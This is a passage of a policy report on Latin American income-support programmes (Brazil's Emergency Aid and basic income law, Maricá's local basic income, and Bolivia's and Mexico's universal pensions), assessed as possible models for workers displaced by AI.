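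The opposite error, refusing people who qualified, received less attention. TCU estimated that about 2.3 million people were wrongly refused. Applicants could contest a refusal in the app, but often the app only repeated the same check in case the records had been updated. Public defenders could consider other documents, but they handled only about 5,000 cases in 2020. The ministry answered 8.4% of the 143 million calls people attempted to make to its telephone line. Applicants filed more than 225,000 lawsuits between April and July. Municipal social assistance offices had no formal role in the programme.

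Like Brazil, Argentina took applications for its emergency family income, which paid 10,000 pesos three times in 2020. The government expected to pay about 3.6 million people and paid almost nine million. Colombia's Ingreso Solidario paid 160,000 pesos a month to about three million households, which officials chose from existing records. Poor families didn't have to apply, but old records don't show who has just lost their income. Brazil's combination of a register and open applications seems the better model for displaced workers.

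### Borrowing the money, and the missing evidence on work

Brazil could spend about 4% of GDP on one benefit in 2020 because Congress had suspended the usual spending limits and the government borrowed. TCU (2020) reports that the benefit's budget more than tripled, to R$321.8 billion, as the government extended the payments and the number of recipients reached 68 million instead of the expected 45.5 million. The economy ministry expected R$141 billion in additional interest over ten years, almost half as much as the 2020 payments.

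A government can reasonably borrow to cover a temporary shock, since future taxpayers will be earning normally. If AI permanently reduced wages, the government would face a similar bill every year. It would have to choose a permanent tax to pay that bill, which Brazil did not have to do in 2020.

Like the short trials, the aid is a poor guide to how people work when they expect support for years. The authorities also wanted many recipients to stay at home. A fall in work during those months could have come from the virus, closed businesses or the payment.

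Under a separate scheme for formal employees, employers could cut hours or suspend contracts while the state made up part of the lost pay. Nearly 10 million workers took part in 2020. The scheme helped people keep jobs that employers would need them to do again after the lockdowns. If AI has taken over the work, a wage subsidy would only delay their dismissal.

### What a dismissed formal worker receives

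*Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, by Gerard and Naritomi, describes three kinds of support that formal employees in Brazil are entitled to when dismissed without cause. The first is a severance account, the FGTS, into which the employer deposits 8% of the wage each month. Workers can normally withdraw the full balance on dismissal, but since 2020 those who choose yearly withdrawals give up this right. The second is severance pay from the employer, which consists of at least one month's wage as notice and a fine equal to 40% of the FGTS deposits.

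The third is unemployment insurance, which starts after a 30-day wait and lasts three to five months, depending on how long the person has worked. Since 2015, first-time claimants have needed at least 12 months of formal work in the previous 18. The monthly payment is at least the minimum wage, and the maximum was R$2,424 in 2025. Workers dismissed for misconduct cannot claim any of this support.

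Suppose the clerk on R$4,863 a month loses the job after five years at that wage. Leaving out interest and smaller entitlements, the clerk would receive:

| Source | Amount | Months of the old wage |
|---|---|---|
| Severance account | R$23,342 | 4.8 |
| Employer's fine | R$9,337 | 1.9 |
| Notice pay | R$4,863 | 1.0 |
| Five insurance payments at the 2025 maximum | R$12,120 | 2.5 |
| Total | R$49,662 | 10.2 |

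This would replace the clerk's whole wage for about ten months, far more than Bolsa Família would pay, but nearly half of it is the clerk's own savings. If the only work left pays the minimum wage, the total would cover the difference between the old wage and the new one for about 15 months. After that the money would run out, even if the lower wage lasted for the rest of the clerk's career. A worker with one year in the job would have much less.

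### Spending, crime and health after job loss

Gerard and Naritomi followed the spending of about 400,000 workers in the state of São Paulo between 2010 and 2015. The state rewarded shoppers for putting their tax number on receipts, which let the researchers link purchases to employment records. They compared workers who lost their jobs with workers who kept theirs.

Dismissed workers raised their spending by about 35% when their lump sums arrived. Within a year they were spending 14% less than they would have without the dismissal, or 17% less if they still had no formal job. Their spending fell by another 8–13% when unemployment insurance ran out, although they knew the date in advance. Workers dismissed for misconduct, who got no lump sum, cut their spending sharply at once.

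The receipts do not cover rent or most services, so overall living standards could have fallen by more or less than measured. But the pattern appeared even for food, so people were probably not just replacing durable goods such as fridges. Gerard and Naritomi think that many people find it hard to save money for later months. Most of the claimants they interviewed said they would not want their unemployment insurance all at once, often because they feared spending it too quickly. Monthly payments therefore suit a long period without work better than a lump sum of the same value.

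Job loss can increase crime as well as reduce spending. In *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (2022), Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio linked employment records to criminal prosecutions. They studied mass layoffs to avoid counting people who had lost their jobs because of their own behaviour. The probability of committing a crime rose by 23% among workers who lost their jobs, and by slightly less among sons who lived with them. The increase among workers came entirely from those who were young or had held their jobs only briefly.

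Unemployment insurance prevented this increase only while the payments lasted. Workers qualified only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff that led to their previous claim, so Britto and colleagues compared people just above and just below that limit. Those who qualified committed fewer crimes while they were being paid, but the difference disappeared as soon as the payments stopped. Since both groups were out of formal work, lack of cash is a more likely cause than idle time.

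Sonia Bhalotra and colleagues used the same 16-month limit in *Job Displacement, Unemployment Benefits and Domestic Violence* and found that domestic violence rose after either a man or a woman lost a job. Unemployment insurance for men did not reduce the violence during the payments, and violence was higher after they ended. Benefits ease the strain on a family budget, but they may also lengthen the time a violent man spends at home.

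Losing a job can also harm health. *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance and Health*, by Guilherme Amorim and colleagues, reports that among men who lost jobs in mass layoffs, hospital admissions rose by about a third and deaths by nearly a quarter, with no such effect among women. Both rates started low, since most of the workers were young enough to be fairly healthy. A permanent income might prevent some of this harm, but the domestic violence results are a reason to doubt that it would prevent all of it.

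### Regions that lost their industries

The studies of layoffs follow people who could look for similar work elsewhere. When a whole industry shrinks, other local employers are often in trouble too. This happened in Brazil after the government cut its average import tariff from 30.5% to 12.8% between 1990 and 1995. Some regions had specialised in industries that lost most of their tariff protection, while others were barely affected.

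Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak compared these regions over two decades in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017). Formal employment and earnings fell in the harder-hit regions relative to the rest, and the gap kept growing. The effect on earnings was about three times as large after 20 years as after ten. Few workers left the harder-hit regions, though economists usually expect workers to leave a depressed region until wages recover. Firms invested elsewhere, and the loss of neighbouring businesses made the remaining ones less productive.

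In *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade* (2019), Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that more people in the harder-hit regions were without any work in the first decade. Later, many of them had informal jobs.

These comparisons measure only how regions fared relative to one another, so they don't show whether Brazil as a whole gained or lost from trade. AI may also affect regions more evenly than trade did. But the finding that losses can grow for 20 years suggests that designing support around a one- or two-year transition would be risky.

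Transfers did not prevent the regional losses. Brazil had no national cash transfer for poor working-age families when the tariffs fell, and the formal earnings gap was still growing after Bolsa Família began in 2003. Local public services also weakened. Dix-Carneiro, Rodrigo Soares and Gabriel Ulyssea found in *Economic Shocks and Crime* (2018) that government spending fell in the harder-hit regions relative to others, and that crime rose for several years before returning to normal.

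Evidence on industrial robots is more relevant to AI in one respect, because the job losses come from a technology that does people's work, although the robots were often in another country. Marius Faber found in *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) that robots in the United States reduced employment in Mexican areas that had exported the same kinds of goods. In *U.S. Robots and Their Impacts in the Tropics* (2020), Adriana Kugler and colleagues found lower employment and earnings among exposed workers in Colombia, especially women, older people and employees of smaller firms. Brazil may have a similar problem, since Henry Stemmler's *Automated Deindustrialization* (2023) links foreign robots to a shift out of manufacturing there.

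The Mexican and Colombian studies estimate losses relative to less exposed workers or places, and neither measures how much of the lost income was replaced by transfers.

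## Universal payments that were actually made

Brazil's Emergency Aid missed people who lost their income after applications had closed, and people who had earned too much two years earlier. A payment to everyone in a town or an age group avoids both problems, because officials do not need to know who has lost income. No Latin American country pays a basic income to its whole population. But the Brazilian city of Maricá has raised the income limit for its payment far above the poverty line, and Bolivia and Mexico pay pensions to nearly all older people.

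### Maricá's local basic income

Maricá, a coastal city of about 200,000 people an hour from Rio de Janeiro, receives a large share of the revenue from nearby offshore oil. In 2013 it created a conditional transfer modelled on Bolsa Família. It dropped the conditions in 2015, and in 2019 it began paying a fixed sum for each person instead of each household, under the name Renda Básica de Cidadania ("citizens' basic income").

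To qualify, people must have lived in the city for three years, be on the Cadastro Único and have a household income of no more than three minimum wages. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and campaigners, therefore says in its *Note* that the payment does not meet its definition of basic income. *Welfare Effects of a Permanent Unconditional Cash Transfer Program* (Balakrishnan, Costa and colleagues, 2024) reports that the city loads each family's money onto a single card, so the payment is not fully individual either.

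Maricá had enrolled 42,000 people by the end of 2019, about a quarter of its residents. A second expansion in 2023 brought the number to about 93,000, according to *Policy Implications of the Maricá Basic Income Evaluation* (Jain Family Institute, 2025). In January 2026 municipal staff were still going door to door, partly to help residents enrol, according to the city gazette (Prefeitura de Maricá, 2026).

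The monthly payment was R$300 per person for most of the pandemic. The city set it at R$200 in 2022, when the poverty line was R$210 per person, according to Jain Family Institute (2022). The city raised the payment slightly at the end of 2023.

Residents receive the money in mumbucas, units of a digital currency worth one real each, and can spend it only at registered businesses in the city. Many residents work in Rio or Niterói and might otherwise shop there. According to Prefeitura de Maricá's *Plano de Trabalho*, a work plan for the community bank that runs the currency, shopkeepers can spend their mumbucas at other local businesses or transfer them to an ordinary bank account. The currency therefore guarantees only that the first purchase is local. The plan budgets R$21.4 million to run the bank for a year, roughly a tenth of what the basic income costs at R$200 per person, though the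 bank also pays other benefits and city salaries.

The high income limit would help the clerk from the earlier examples. If the clerk lost a job paying R$4,863 and the partner still earned the minimum wage, the family would get nothing from Bolsa Família and R$600 a month from Maricá, only 12% of the lost wage. The family would also need to have lived in Maricá for three years and to enrol, and the city held no large enrolment drive between 2020 and October 2023.

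### What the evaluation found

Balakrishnan and colleagues surveyed 5,182 households between September 2021 and April 2022. Just over half received the basic income, and the rest were on the Cadastro Único but did not. The researchers matched the two groups on age, race, schooling, earlier income and other characteristics. They published their plan before analysing the data.

The average recipient household got $180 a month, in dollars adjusted for Brazil's lower prices. Its income from other sources was $77 lower than that of similar households, so its total income was only $104, or 9%, higher. It therefore lost about 43 cents of other income for each dollar it received, compared with 18 cents in OpenResearch's US trial and 52 cents among US lottery winners.

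Earnings from work were 17% lower. Hours were 7% lower for the person interviewed and 13% lower for other household members, but chance could explain both differences. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that some people moved to more pleasant jobs with lower pay, though they have no direct evidence of this. A 13% fall in hours would matter if it were real, so the Jain Family Institute, which funded the research, goes too far in calling the fall "negligible". When the researchers matched households a different way, the fall in the interviewee's hours became statistically significant, while the fall in non-transfer income was no longer significant.

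The comparison has other weaknesses. Some families without the payment had probably arrived too recently to qualify, and people who have just moved to a city often moved for a job, so they might have earned more than established residents even if nobody had received the transfer. The researchers also discarded 29% of the interviews because those households had no close counterpart in the other group. For part of the survey period, the payment was at its pandemic level and the city was encouraging people to stay at home.

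Recipient households had slightly more adults who did not work, perhaps because relatives moved in to collect the payment, but this result did not hold under stricter checks. Recipients also saved less than similar families, perhaps because mumbucas earn no interest. That would be a drawback for anyone who needed savings for a long period without work.

Companion studies found that formal employment grew more in Maricá than in similar municipalities, especially during the pandemic. This is encouraging for local business, but Maricá was also spending oil money on free buses, credit for small firms and much else, so the studies measure the effect of the whole oil boom. Nobody has separated out the effect of the basic income.

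### Bolivia's pension from age 60

In 2019 about a quarter of older people in Latin America and the Caribbean had no pension, according to Santos Garcia and colleagues. Bolivia had largely closed that gap with the Renta Dignidad ("dignity pension"), which it has paid since 2008 to resident citizens aged 60 or over. The pension has no income test, although people on the state payroll cannot claim it. In 2019 the government set it at 350 bolivianos a month (about $50) for people with no other pension and 300 for those with a contributory pension. The higher figure was about a sixth of the minimum wage.

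Most of the money comes from natural gas. The 2007 law that created the pension funded it with 30% of the hydrocarbon tax revenue that regional governments, municipalities and other public bodies had been receiving, plus dividends from partly state-owned companies. Regional leaders in the east, where much of the gas is, fought to get their share back, and the dispute contributed to the violent unrest of 2008.

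The pension reached 91% of people over 60 and cost about 1% of GDP, according to a brief by the International Labour Organization. The organization also credits it with a 14% fall in poverty among recipients' households. A 2013 study by UDAPE, the Bolivian government's policy analysis unit, estimated that the pension raised those households' income per person by about 16%.

The pension was especially useful when people suddenly lost their incomes. *Stepping Up During a Crisis* (2021), by Nicolas Bottan, Bridget Hoffmann and Diego Vera-Cossio, compares households on either side of the age limit during the pandemic. Eligibility reduced the probability of going hungry by 40%, with particularly large effects in households that had lost their livelihoods. Because the pension was already arriving, nobody had to apply for emergency help or prove a loss. But families with no older member got nothing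 from it, even if they had lost their business.

The evidence on work is more limited. Sebastian Martinez's *Pensions, Poverty and Household Investments in Bolivia* (2005) found that under an earlier version of the pension, food consumption in poor rural households rose by more than the pension was worth, apparently because families invested some of the money in farming. As in Mexico's PROGRESA villages, a small, reliable payment could help a family earn more. Neither result is much evidence about salaried workers, and few people of any age could stop working on a payment of a sixth of the minimum wage.

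### How Mexico replaced Prospera

Mexico moved from a targeted programme to near-universal payments within a few years. In 2018 Prospera, the successor to PROGRESA, was paying about 6.5 million poor families. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, who became president that December, wanted to pay people without going through the programme's officials and local intermediaries. His government closed Prospera in 2019, although PROGRESA's trial had found an increase in schooling and no lasting fall in adult work.

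New scholarships replaced Prospera's school grants. Poor families with children in primary or lower secondary school got 800 pesos a month during the school year, however many children they had. Students in public upper secondary schools got 800 pesos each. Prospera had paid for each child, with larger grants in higher grades, and had added money for food. A family with one young child could therefore gain, while a family with several older children could lose a lot. The government also dropped the required clinic visits and the strict attendance checks.

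At the same time, López Obrador's government expanded the pension. The previous government had paid 580 pesos a month to people aged 65 or over who had little or no other pension. His government more than doubled the amount to 1,275 pesos and extended it to people with other pensions. It first raised the general minimum age to 68, then brought it back to 65 in 2021. In 2026 the pension pays 3,200 pesos a month, a third of the minimum wage, to about 13 million people, and its budget is 526.5 billion pesos, or around 1.4% of GDP.

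Schooling appears to have suffered. In *Rolling Back Progresa* (2025), Fernanda Márquez-Padilla, Susan Parker and Tom Vogl found that school enrolment in places where the old programme had covered many families fell relative to places where it had covered few. The evidence for the later years is weaker because the pandemic closed schools less than a year after the change and may have hit poor areas harder.

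Many of the poorest families also lost cash. The sociologist Máximo Jaramillo-Molina used national household surveys to show that fewer of the poorest households received any social programme in 2020 than in 2018, while coverage rose among better-off households. The official poverty rate fell from 41.9% in 2018 to 36.3% in 2022, but the extreme poverty rate stayed at about 7%. By 2024 the rates had fallen to 29.6% and 5.3%. The transfers cannot explain all of that later improvement, because the minimum wage roughly doubled after inflation between 2018 and 2024.

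The pension also affects work, at least among older people. Sebastián Galiani, Paul Gertler and Rosangela Bando studied an earlier pension for rural Mexicans over 70 in *Non-Contributory Pensions* (2016). The share doing paid work fell by 20%, and most of those who left paid work moved into family businesses. Their symptoms of depression also eased. Few people would object to a 72-year-old giving up farm labour, but the finding is a poor guide to how a 40-year-old would respond.

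| Programme | Reach among the poor | Effect on work | Political record | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maricá's basic income | Most poor families, except newcomers and people not enrolled | Earnings 17% lower; change in hours unclear | Same governing party throughout | Oil revenue |
| Bolivia's pension | Only families with someone aged 60 or over | Little evidence on paid work; more farm investment under an earlier version | Has outlasted several governments | Gas revenue and company dividends |
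| Mexico's pension | Only families with someone aged 65 or over | Less paid work after 70 under an earlier version | In the constitution since 2020 | General budget |
| Prospera (targeted) | Most of the poorest families with children | No lasting fall in its original trial | Closed after 22 years | General budget |

### Whether the poor get more from a universal payment

Supporters of universal programmes argue that voters will pay more for a benefit they expect to receive. In *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme found that rich democracies with less targeting reduced inequality more, because their welfare budgets were larger. Supporters of targeting reply that, with a fixed budget, paying well-off households leaves less for poor ones.

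If Mexico divided its old-age pension's 2026 budget equally among the 38.5 million people who were poor in 2024, each would receive about 1,140 pesos a month, or 5,700 pesos for a family of five. Under the present rules, a poor family gets 3,200 pesos a month from the pension if a grandparent lives with them, and nothing otherwise. Poor Mexicans also die younger on average, so fewer of them live long enough to collect it.

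But Mexico's budget was not fixed. Prospera cost roughly 80 billion pesos in 2018, or perhaps 115 billion in today's money. The pension costs more than four times the latter figure. If a fifth of the pension money reaches the poorest fifth of Mexicans, that is about 105 billion pesos, nearly as much as Prospera's entire budget. So the poor may well receive more in total than they did from Prospera. However, the pension goes to older people, and Prospera's money went mainly to families with children. This helps explain how poverty could fall while some of the poorest families lost out.

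The budgets in Maricá and Bolivia also grew as coverage widened. Maricá more than doubled the number of recipients in 2023 without cutting the payment. When Bolivia replaced its earlier pension in 2008, it lowered the eligibility age from 65 to 60 and raised the annual amount from 1,800 to 2,400 bolivianos. But oil or gas revenue paid for both expansions, so neither shows that voters would have accepted higher taxes. Mexico is stronger evidence because it expanded its pension without a windfall.

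A programme for displaced workers would face the same choice, because much of the money from an equal payment to all adults would go to people who still had good jobs. The three existing schemes pay each person between about an eighth and a third of the minimum wage, which would replace only 4–11% of the lost earnings of someone who had earned three times the minimum wage.

### Political durability

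Mexico offers the clearest case for universal payments as a political strategy. Prospera and its predecessors survived two changes of governing party, in 2000 and 2012, but the next president closed the programme within months. Its recipients were poor, scattered and relatively easy to move to other benefits. The universal old-age pension was added to the constitution in 2020. A transitional clause bars the government from cutting the pension's budget in real terms from one year to the next. In the 2024 presidential election, the main opposition candidate promised to keep the pension. Claudia Sheinbaum, who won, added a smaller one for women aged 60 to 64.

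This popularity may arise partly because older people vote in large numbers and most younger people expect to be old one day. Many workers may never expect AI to take their own jobs, so a benefit for displaced workers might attract less support than a pension, even if it had no income test.

Universal payments can also be fragile. In 1997, Bolivia began paying everyone aged 65 or over a pension of $248 a year, using dividends from companies it had partly privatised. The dividends were too small to sustain that amount. The next government suspended the pension and later offered $60 instead. The full pension returned only when the president who had created it came back to power. By contrast, the targeted Bolsa Família has lasted since 2003, except for the years when the government of Jair Bolsonaro, a critic of the programme, replaced it with one that paid more.

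The Workers' Party has governed Maricá since 2009, so the city's basic income has not yet been tested by a change of governing party, and nobody knows what a rival party would do with it. Any mayor would have a reason to continue it, because it improved recipients' opinion of the mayor who expanded it by 0.16 standard deviations in Balakrishnan and colleagues' survey.

Mexico's constitutional guarantee also commits the government to spending more on pensions as the population ages, even if the monthly amount only keeps up with prices. If AI displaced many younger workers, the government would have to find money for them while still making the guaranteed payment to older people, some of whom already have good pensions.

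### Living on a windfall

Governments can easily promise a universal payment while oil or gas revenue is growing. Bolivia's gas exports earned about $6 billion in 2014 and about $2 billion in 2023. Bolivia kept paying its universal pension, but the amount stayed at 350 bolivianos from 2019 until late 2025, and by then inflation had removed more than a quarter of its value. In December 2025, a new centre-right government raised the pension to 500 bolivianos as it cut fuel subsidies, roughly restoring the pension's lost purchasing power.

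Maricá's risk comes from the courts as well as the oil price. In 2012, Brazil's Congress passed a law that would spread oil royalties, the payments companies make to extract oil, more evenly across the country. The Supreme Court suspended it the following year. In May 2026 the justice in charge of the case, Cármen Lúcia, voted to strike it down, reasoning that producing regions bear the direct effects of extraction and deserve compensation, according to Correio da Manhã's *Dino pede vista e julgamento dos royalties no STF é suspenso* (2026). Another justice then asked for more time. Rio state estimates that it would lose R$9.9 billion in 2026 if the law took full effect, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Halts Vote on Rio’s R$9.9B Oil Royalty Case*.

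The state and its oil-producing municipalities could lose R$50.7 billion between 2026 and 2032, according to *Batalha pelos royalties retorna ao STF* (Silva, 2026). At the end of October, the court postponed the case again without setting a new date (Barbosa, 2026, *Rio pode perder R$ 50 bilhões por decisão do STF sobre royalties*).

Maricá could probably keep paying its basic income through a moderate cut in revenue, because the payments are small relative to that revenue. Paying 93,000 people R$200 a month costs about R$223 million a year. Brazil levies a separate charge on its most productive oil fields, and that charge brought 21 municipalities R$943.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Correio da Manhã (2026). However, a city may not spend its windfall on residents' welfare. Souza (2026) found that the Rio state municipalities most dependent on oil money invested less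 in areas such as health and education.

The same charge could not fund payments this large for the whole country. It raised R$9.43 billion for all levels of government in that quarter. A year of revenue at that rate, shared equally among Brazil's roughly 213 million people, would give each person about R$15 a month. Maricá can pay more than ten times as much because so few people share its portion of the oil money. A tax on AI profits could raise far more than this charge, but if most of those profits arose abroad, Brazil might collect little of the revenue, like a municipality without oil.

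## Brazil's basic income law and why it was never carried out

Long before Maricá paid its first mumbuca, Brazil's federal Law 10.835 of January 2004 created a "citizen's basic income" for every resident, rich or poor. Nearly 23 years later, no president has set its amount.

### What the law promises

The *Lei nº 10.835, de 8 de janeiro de 2004* has five articles. The first creates a right to a yearly cash benefit from 2005, whatever the recipient's economic circumstances. It covers all Brazilians living in the country and foreigners who have lived there for at least five years. The government may pay the benefit in equal monthly instalments. The benefit is exempt from income tax, so a government that wanted some of the money back from richer recipients would have to tax their other income more.

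The law requires the payment to be the same for everyone and to cover each person's minimum spending on food, education and health, but not rent or transport. The same sentence also requires the government to consider Brazil's level of development and what the budget allows. If a person needs R$300 a month for food, education and health but the budget allows only R$60, the law does not specify which figure applies.

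The law requires coverage to grow in stages, at the executive's discretion, starting with the neediest people, and sets no date for any stage after the first. The clause on stages concerns only who gets the money. A government could follow it by paying the same small sum to everyone in the poorest tenth of the population, then adding the next tenth. Nothing in the clause allows the government to pay families different amounts or to impose conditions such as school attendance.

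Article 2 of Law 10.835 leaves the amount to the executive, which must follow the Fiscal Responsibility Law of 2000. That law requires a government creating a lasting expense to estimate its cost for three years and show how it will pay for it, through permanently higher revenue or permanent cuts elsewhere. Law 10.835 also required the 2005 budget to include enough money for the first stage, and later budget plans to specify what other spending would be reduced to fund the rest. Congress left future governments to find the money, without naming a tax to raise or a programme to cut.

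The basic income is the most useful benefit in Brazilian law for someone who has just lost a good job, because the dismissed clerk from the earlier examples would already have been receiving it before the dismissal.

### From a bill with numbers to a law without them

Eduardo Suplicy, an economist and Workers' Party senator for São Paulo, first proposed a negative income tax. His 1991 bill covered people aged 25 or over who earned less than 45,000 cruzeiros a month, about $150 at the time. The government would pay them between 30% and 50% of the gap between their income and that amount. At 30%, someone with no income would receive 13,500 cruzeiros and someone earning 25,000 would receive 6,000.

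The bill would have started with people over 60 in 1993 and added younger groups each year until it reached everyone over 25 in 2000. The Senate passed it in December 1991 without a vote against, but it stalled in the lower house. Meanwhile, the economist José Márcio Camargo argued that the money should go first to families who kept their children in school, and Campinas and the Federal District took up that idea in 1995.

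Suplicy came to prefer a payment with no income test. In December 2001 he proposed an "unconditional basic income" in *Projeto de Lei do Senado n° 266, de 2001* (Suplicy, 2001). The Senate's economic committee gave the bill to Francelino Pereira, a senator from a conservative party. Suplicy has often said that Pereira liked the idea but wanted it to comply with the Fiscal Responsibility Law, and suggested introducing it in stages, starting with the neediest. Suplicy agreed. When the bill reached President Lula, the finance minister, Antonio Palocci, advised him that he could sign it because the payment would be introduced gradually.

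Lula signed the universal basic income law on 8 January 2004. The next day he signed the Bolsa Família law, the Presidência da República's *Lei nº 10.836, de 9 de janeiro de 2004* (2004), which confirmed an executive measure of 2003. Because of that earlier measure, Bolsa Família already had an administration, a budget and people receiving payments, while the amount of the basic income had still not been set.

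*O caminho em direção à renda básica de cidadania universal e incondicional* (Suplicy, Ferreira and Carvalho, 2019) calls Brazil the first country to pass a law establishing a basic income. The law was a real achievement for one senator, but getting it passed meant accepting a clause that introduced the income in stages, which let later governments postpone universal coverage indefinitely.

### How Bolsa Família became the first stage

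The law's first test came within a year, when Congress examined the 2005 budget. Senator Sibá Machado, who was responsible for the social spending chapter, found no money set aside for the basic income. In his report of 15 December 2004, he recommended that the government comply with the law.

Six days later he changed his mind, explaining in *Adendo ao Relatório Setorial da Área Temática VIII* that Suplicy had given him some clarifications (Machado, 2004). He now accepted Bolsa Família's payments to families in extreme poverty as equivalent to the first stage of the basic income. Under this interpretation, the government had met its obligation without spending more, since the budget already included money for Bolsa Família. Machado replaced his recommendation to comply with one to make the interpretation official.

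Machado argued that both laws were meant to help people afford food, health care and education, and that the basic income law put the neediest first. But Bolsa Família paid families different amounts and set conditions. The staging clause allows neither, so he read the clause too broadly.

Suplicy saw the two programmes as different. In a passage Machado included, he described a future in which everybody would receive the payment and richer people would contribute more towards it. Nobody would have to declare a low income and feel ashamed of it, and families would know a year ahead what they would get. He thought the school and vaccination conditions were good in themselves, but he wanted to move towards a payment without them.

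His position made political sense in 2004 because Bolsa Família was his own party's main social programme, and a senator who insisted on a separate budget for the basic income would probably have got nothing. But once Bolsa Família counted as compliance with the law, no minister had to set an amount for the universal payment or plan a second stage.

### The Supreme Court case

In 2020 the federal public defender's office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, took the matter to the Supreme Court. Its client was an unemployed, homeless man in Porto Alegre with an intellectual disability, who had been receiving R$91 a month from Bolsa Família. The office argued that the man had a legal right to a basic income but could not exercise it because the executive had never set the amount.

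Case 7.300 was a writ of injunction, a Brazilian remedy for people who can't exercise a constitutional right because the state has failed to issue the necessary rules. The government objected that this was the wrong kind of action, and also cited the cost and the executive's discretion over the stages of implementation.

Marco Aurélio (2021), the rapporteur, or the justice who proposes a decision to the others, rejected all of this. In *Voto*, he reasoned that a missing presidential decree counts as a missing rule. He argued that citizenship means more than voting, because people without food or schooling cannot take part in politics as equals, and people who depend on someone more powerful are not free to disagree with that person. He did not accept lack of money as an excuse, since the law had required governments to budget for the payment from 2005 and they had repeatedly failed to do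 so.

Marco Aurélio proposed giving the president one year to issue rules. Until the president issued them, the basic income would equal the minimum wage, which was R$1,100 a month at the time. Marco Aurélio set the amount to match the benefit that Brazil pays to poor elderly and disabled people, because that benefit also aims to guarantee a minimum standard of living.

The proposed order answered one man's claim, but under the law's equal-value clause, if he was entitled to R$1,100 a month, so was every other resident. Paying that to about 213 million people would have cost R$2.8 trillion a year, nearly a third of Brazil's GDP.

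In April 2021 most of the justices instead followed Gilmar Mendes, who upheld the claim only in part. They ordered the president to set a benefit amount from 2022 for people in poverty or extreme poverty, then defined as monthly incomes below R$178 and R$89 per person, respectively. They also urged the government and Congress to update Bolsa Família's payments and, if possible, merge the existing programmes.

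The majority relied partly on the Constitution, which makes reducing poverty a basic aim of the state but did not then mention a basic income for everybody. Bolsa Família had lost value to inflation and had a long waiting list, so the state was failing people it had a clear duty to protect. The justices saw no comparable failure towards people who could support themselves. The majority also feared that a minimum-wage payment would harm public finances, and thought elected politicians should decide the amount.

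The court read the law cautiously, which was sensible as far as cost was concerned. But the law requires only that the poorest be paid first, while the court treated them as the only group with an enforceable claim and set a deadline only for the first stage.

### Auxílio Brasil and the constitutional amendment

Jair Bolsonaro's government used the ruling to justify replacing Bolsa Família with Auxílio Brasil, which began in November 2021 and had a poverty line of R$210 per person by the end of the year. Bolsonaro also had political reasons for the change, since an election was a year away and Brazilians associated Bolsa Família with Lula. The law creating Auxílio Brasil described it as a stage in a gradual move towards a universal basic income, but the programme kept the income test and the conditions.

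To pay for a minimum of R$400 per family, the government needed room under a constitutional limit on spending. Congress made room by postponing payment of some of the state's court-ordered debts. One of the two amendments it passed to do this, number 114 of December 2021, also changed Article 6 of the Constitution to give every Brazilian in a situation of "social vulnerability" a social right to a basic family income through a permanent programme.

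The new right is harder to repeal than the 2004 law, because repeal would take a three-fifths vote in both houses of Congress, but it is weaker in most other respects. It covers only vulnerable people, provides income for families instead of individuals, and leaves the access rules to ordinary law, subject to fiscal and budget rules.

The return of Bolsa Família in 2023 changed little in this respect. The first article of that year's law, as published by the Câmara dos Deputados, again describes the programme as a stage towards universal basic income, citing both the 2004 law and the amendment, but does not describe the next stage. The per-person payment, R$164 since October 2026, is even called the "citizenship income benefit", but because of the family minimum of R$691, it determines the basic amount only in families of five or more.

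| Source of the right | Who has it | Amount | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 10.835 (2004) | Every resident Brazilian, and foreigners after five years | Equal for all and enough for basic food, education and health | Stages at the executive's discretion; fiscal rules |
| Supreme Court order (2021) | People in poverty or extreme poverty | Left to the president | Applied from 2022 |
| Article 6 of the Constitution (since 2021) | Brazilians in social vulnerability, through their families | Left to ordinary law | Fiscal and budget rules |
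| Bolsa Família law (2023) | Registered families with up to R$218 per person | Varies with family size and ages | Number of recipients must fit the budget |

The clerk has a right only under the first of these, unless the family's income falls low enough. "Social vulnerability" could include someone who has just lost a career, but Congress would first have to write that into the access rules.

### The December 2022 ruling on the spending ceiling

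Writ 7.300 did not give Brazilians a universal income, but it greatly helped Bolsa Família. Lula won the 2022 election after promising at least R$600 per family plus R$150 for each young child, but the budget he inherited did not have enough money for this. His allies proposed a constitutional amendment to raise the spending ceiling. According to Brasil de Fato, it would add at least R$145 billion for 2023, including R$75 billion for Bolsa Família. The Senate approved the amendment, but the lower house moved slowly, and deputies close to its speaker, Arthur Lira, wanted posts in the new government in return for their support.

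Rede Sustentabilidade, a small party allied with Lula, went back to the Supreme Court, and on 18 December 2022 Gilmar Mendes ruled in its favour. In the passage that Tudo em Dia quotes, he allowed the government to keep funding the programme through "extraordinary credit", a form of emergency spending, and held that it did not count towards the ceiling. Congresso em Foco reports that the ruling let the senator drafting the budget include both the R$600 minimum and the child payments.

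Lira's allies could no longer threaten to leave the poorest families without their R$600. The lower house passed the amendment within days but allowed the extra spending for one year instead of two.

This is the best evidence that the legal right had practical value. In 2022, a single justice relied on an order to fight poverty to let the government spend beyond a constitutional limit. A president facing mass job losses might try the same argument for families who had become poor. It would be harder to use for replacing a clerk's wages, because both the order and the ruling concern poverty.

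### How elections have set the amount

Since no law fixes the amount or links it to prices, presidents choose when to raise it, often in election years. Dilma Rousseff announced a 10% increase in 2014, and Michel Temer announced one of 5.67% in 2018. Presidents also raised it in years without a presidential election, including 2011 and 2016, so votes cannot be the only motive.

The 2022 increase was much larger. Brazilian electoral law bans new handouts in an election year, except in emergencies or through programmes already running the year before. In July, three months before the election, Congress amended the Constitution to declare a state of emergency over fuel prices. This let the government raise Auxílio Brasil's minimum from R$400 to R$600 until December, admit families from the waiting list, and create payments for lorry and taxi drivers. The package cost R$41 billion. Although Bolsonaro's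 opponents had an interest in stopping it, only one senator voted against it.

In August 2024, in a separate case from writ 7.300, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had violated the Constitution. The majority held that handing out benefits so close to an election gave the sitting president an unfair advantage. The court did not make recipients return the money. The ruling came two years after the payments, when Bolsonaro had already lost the election, but it may deter a future government from doing the same.

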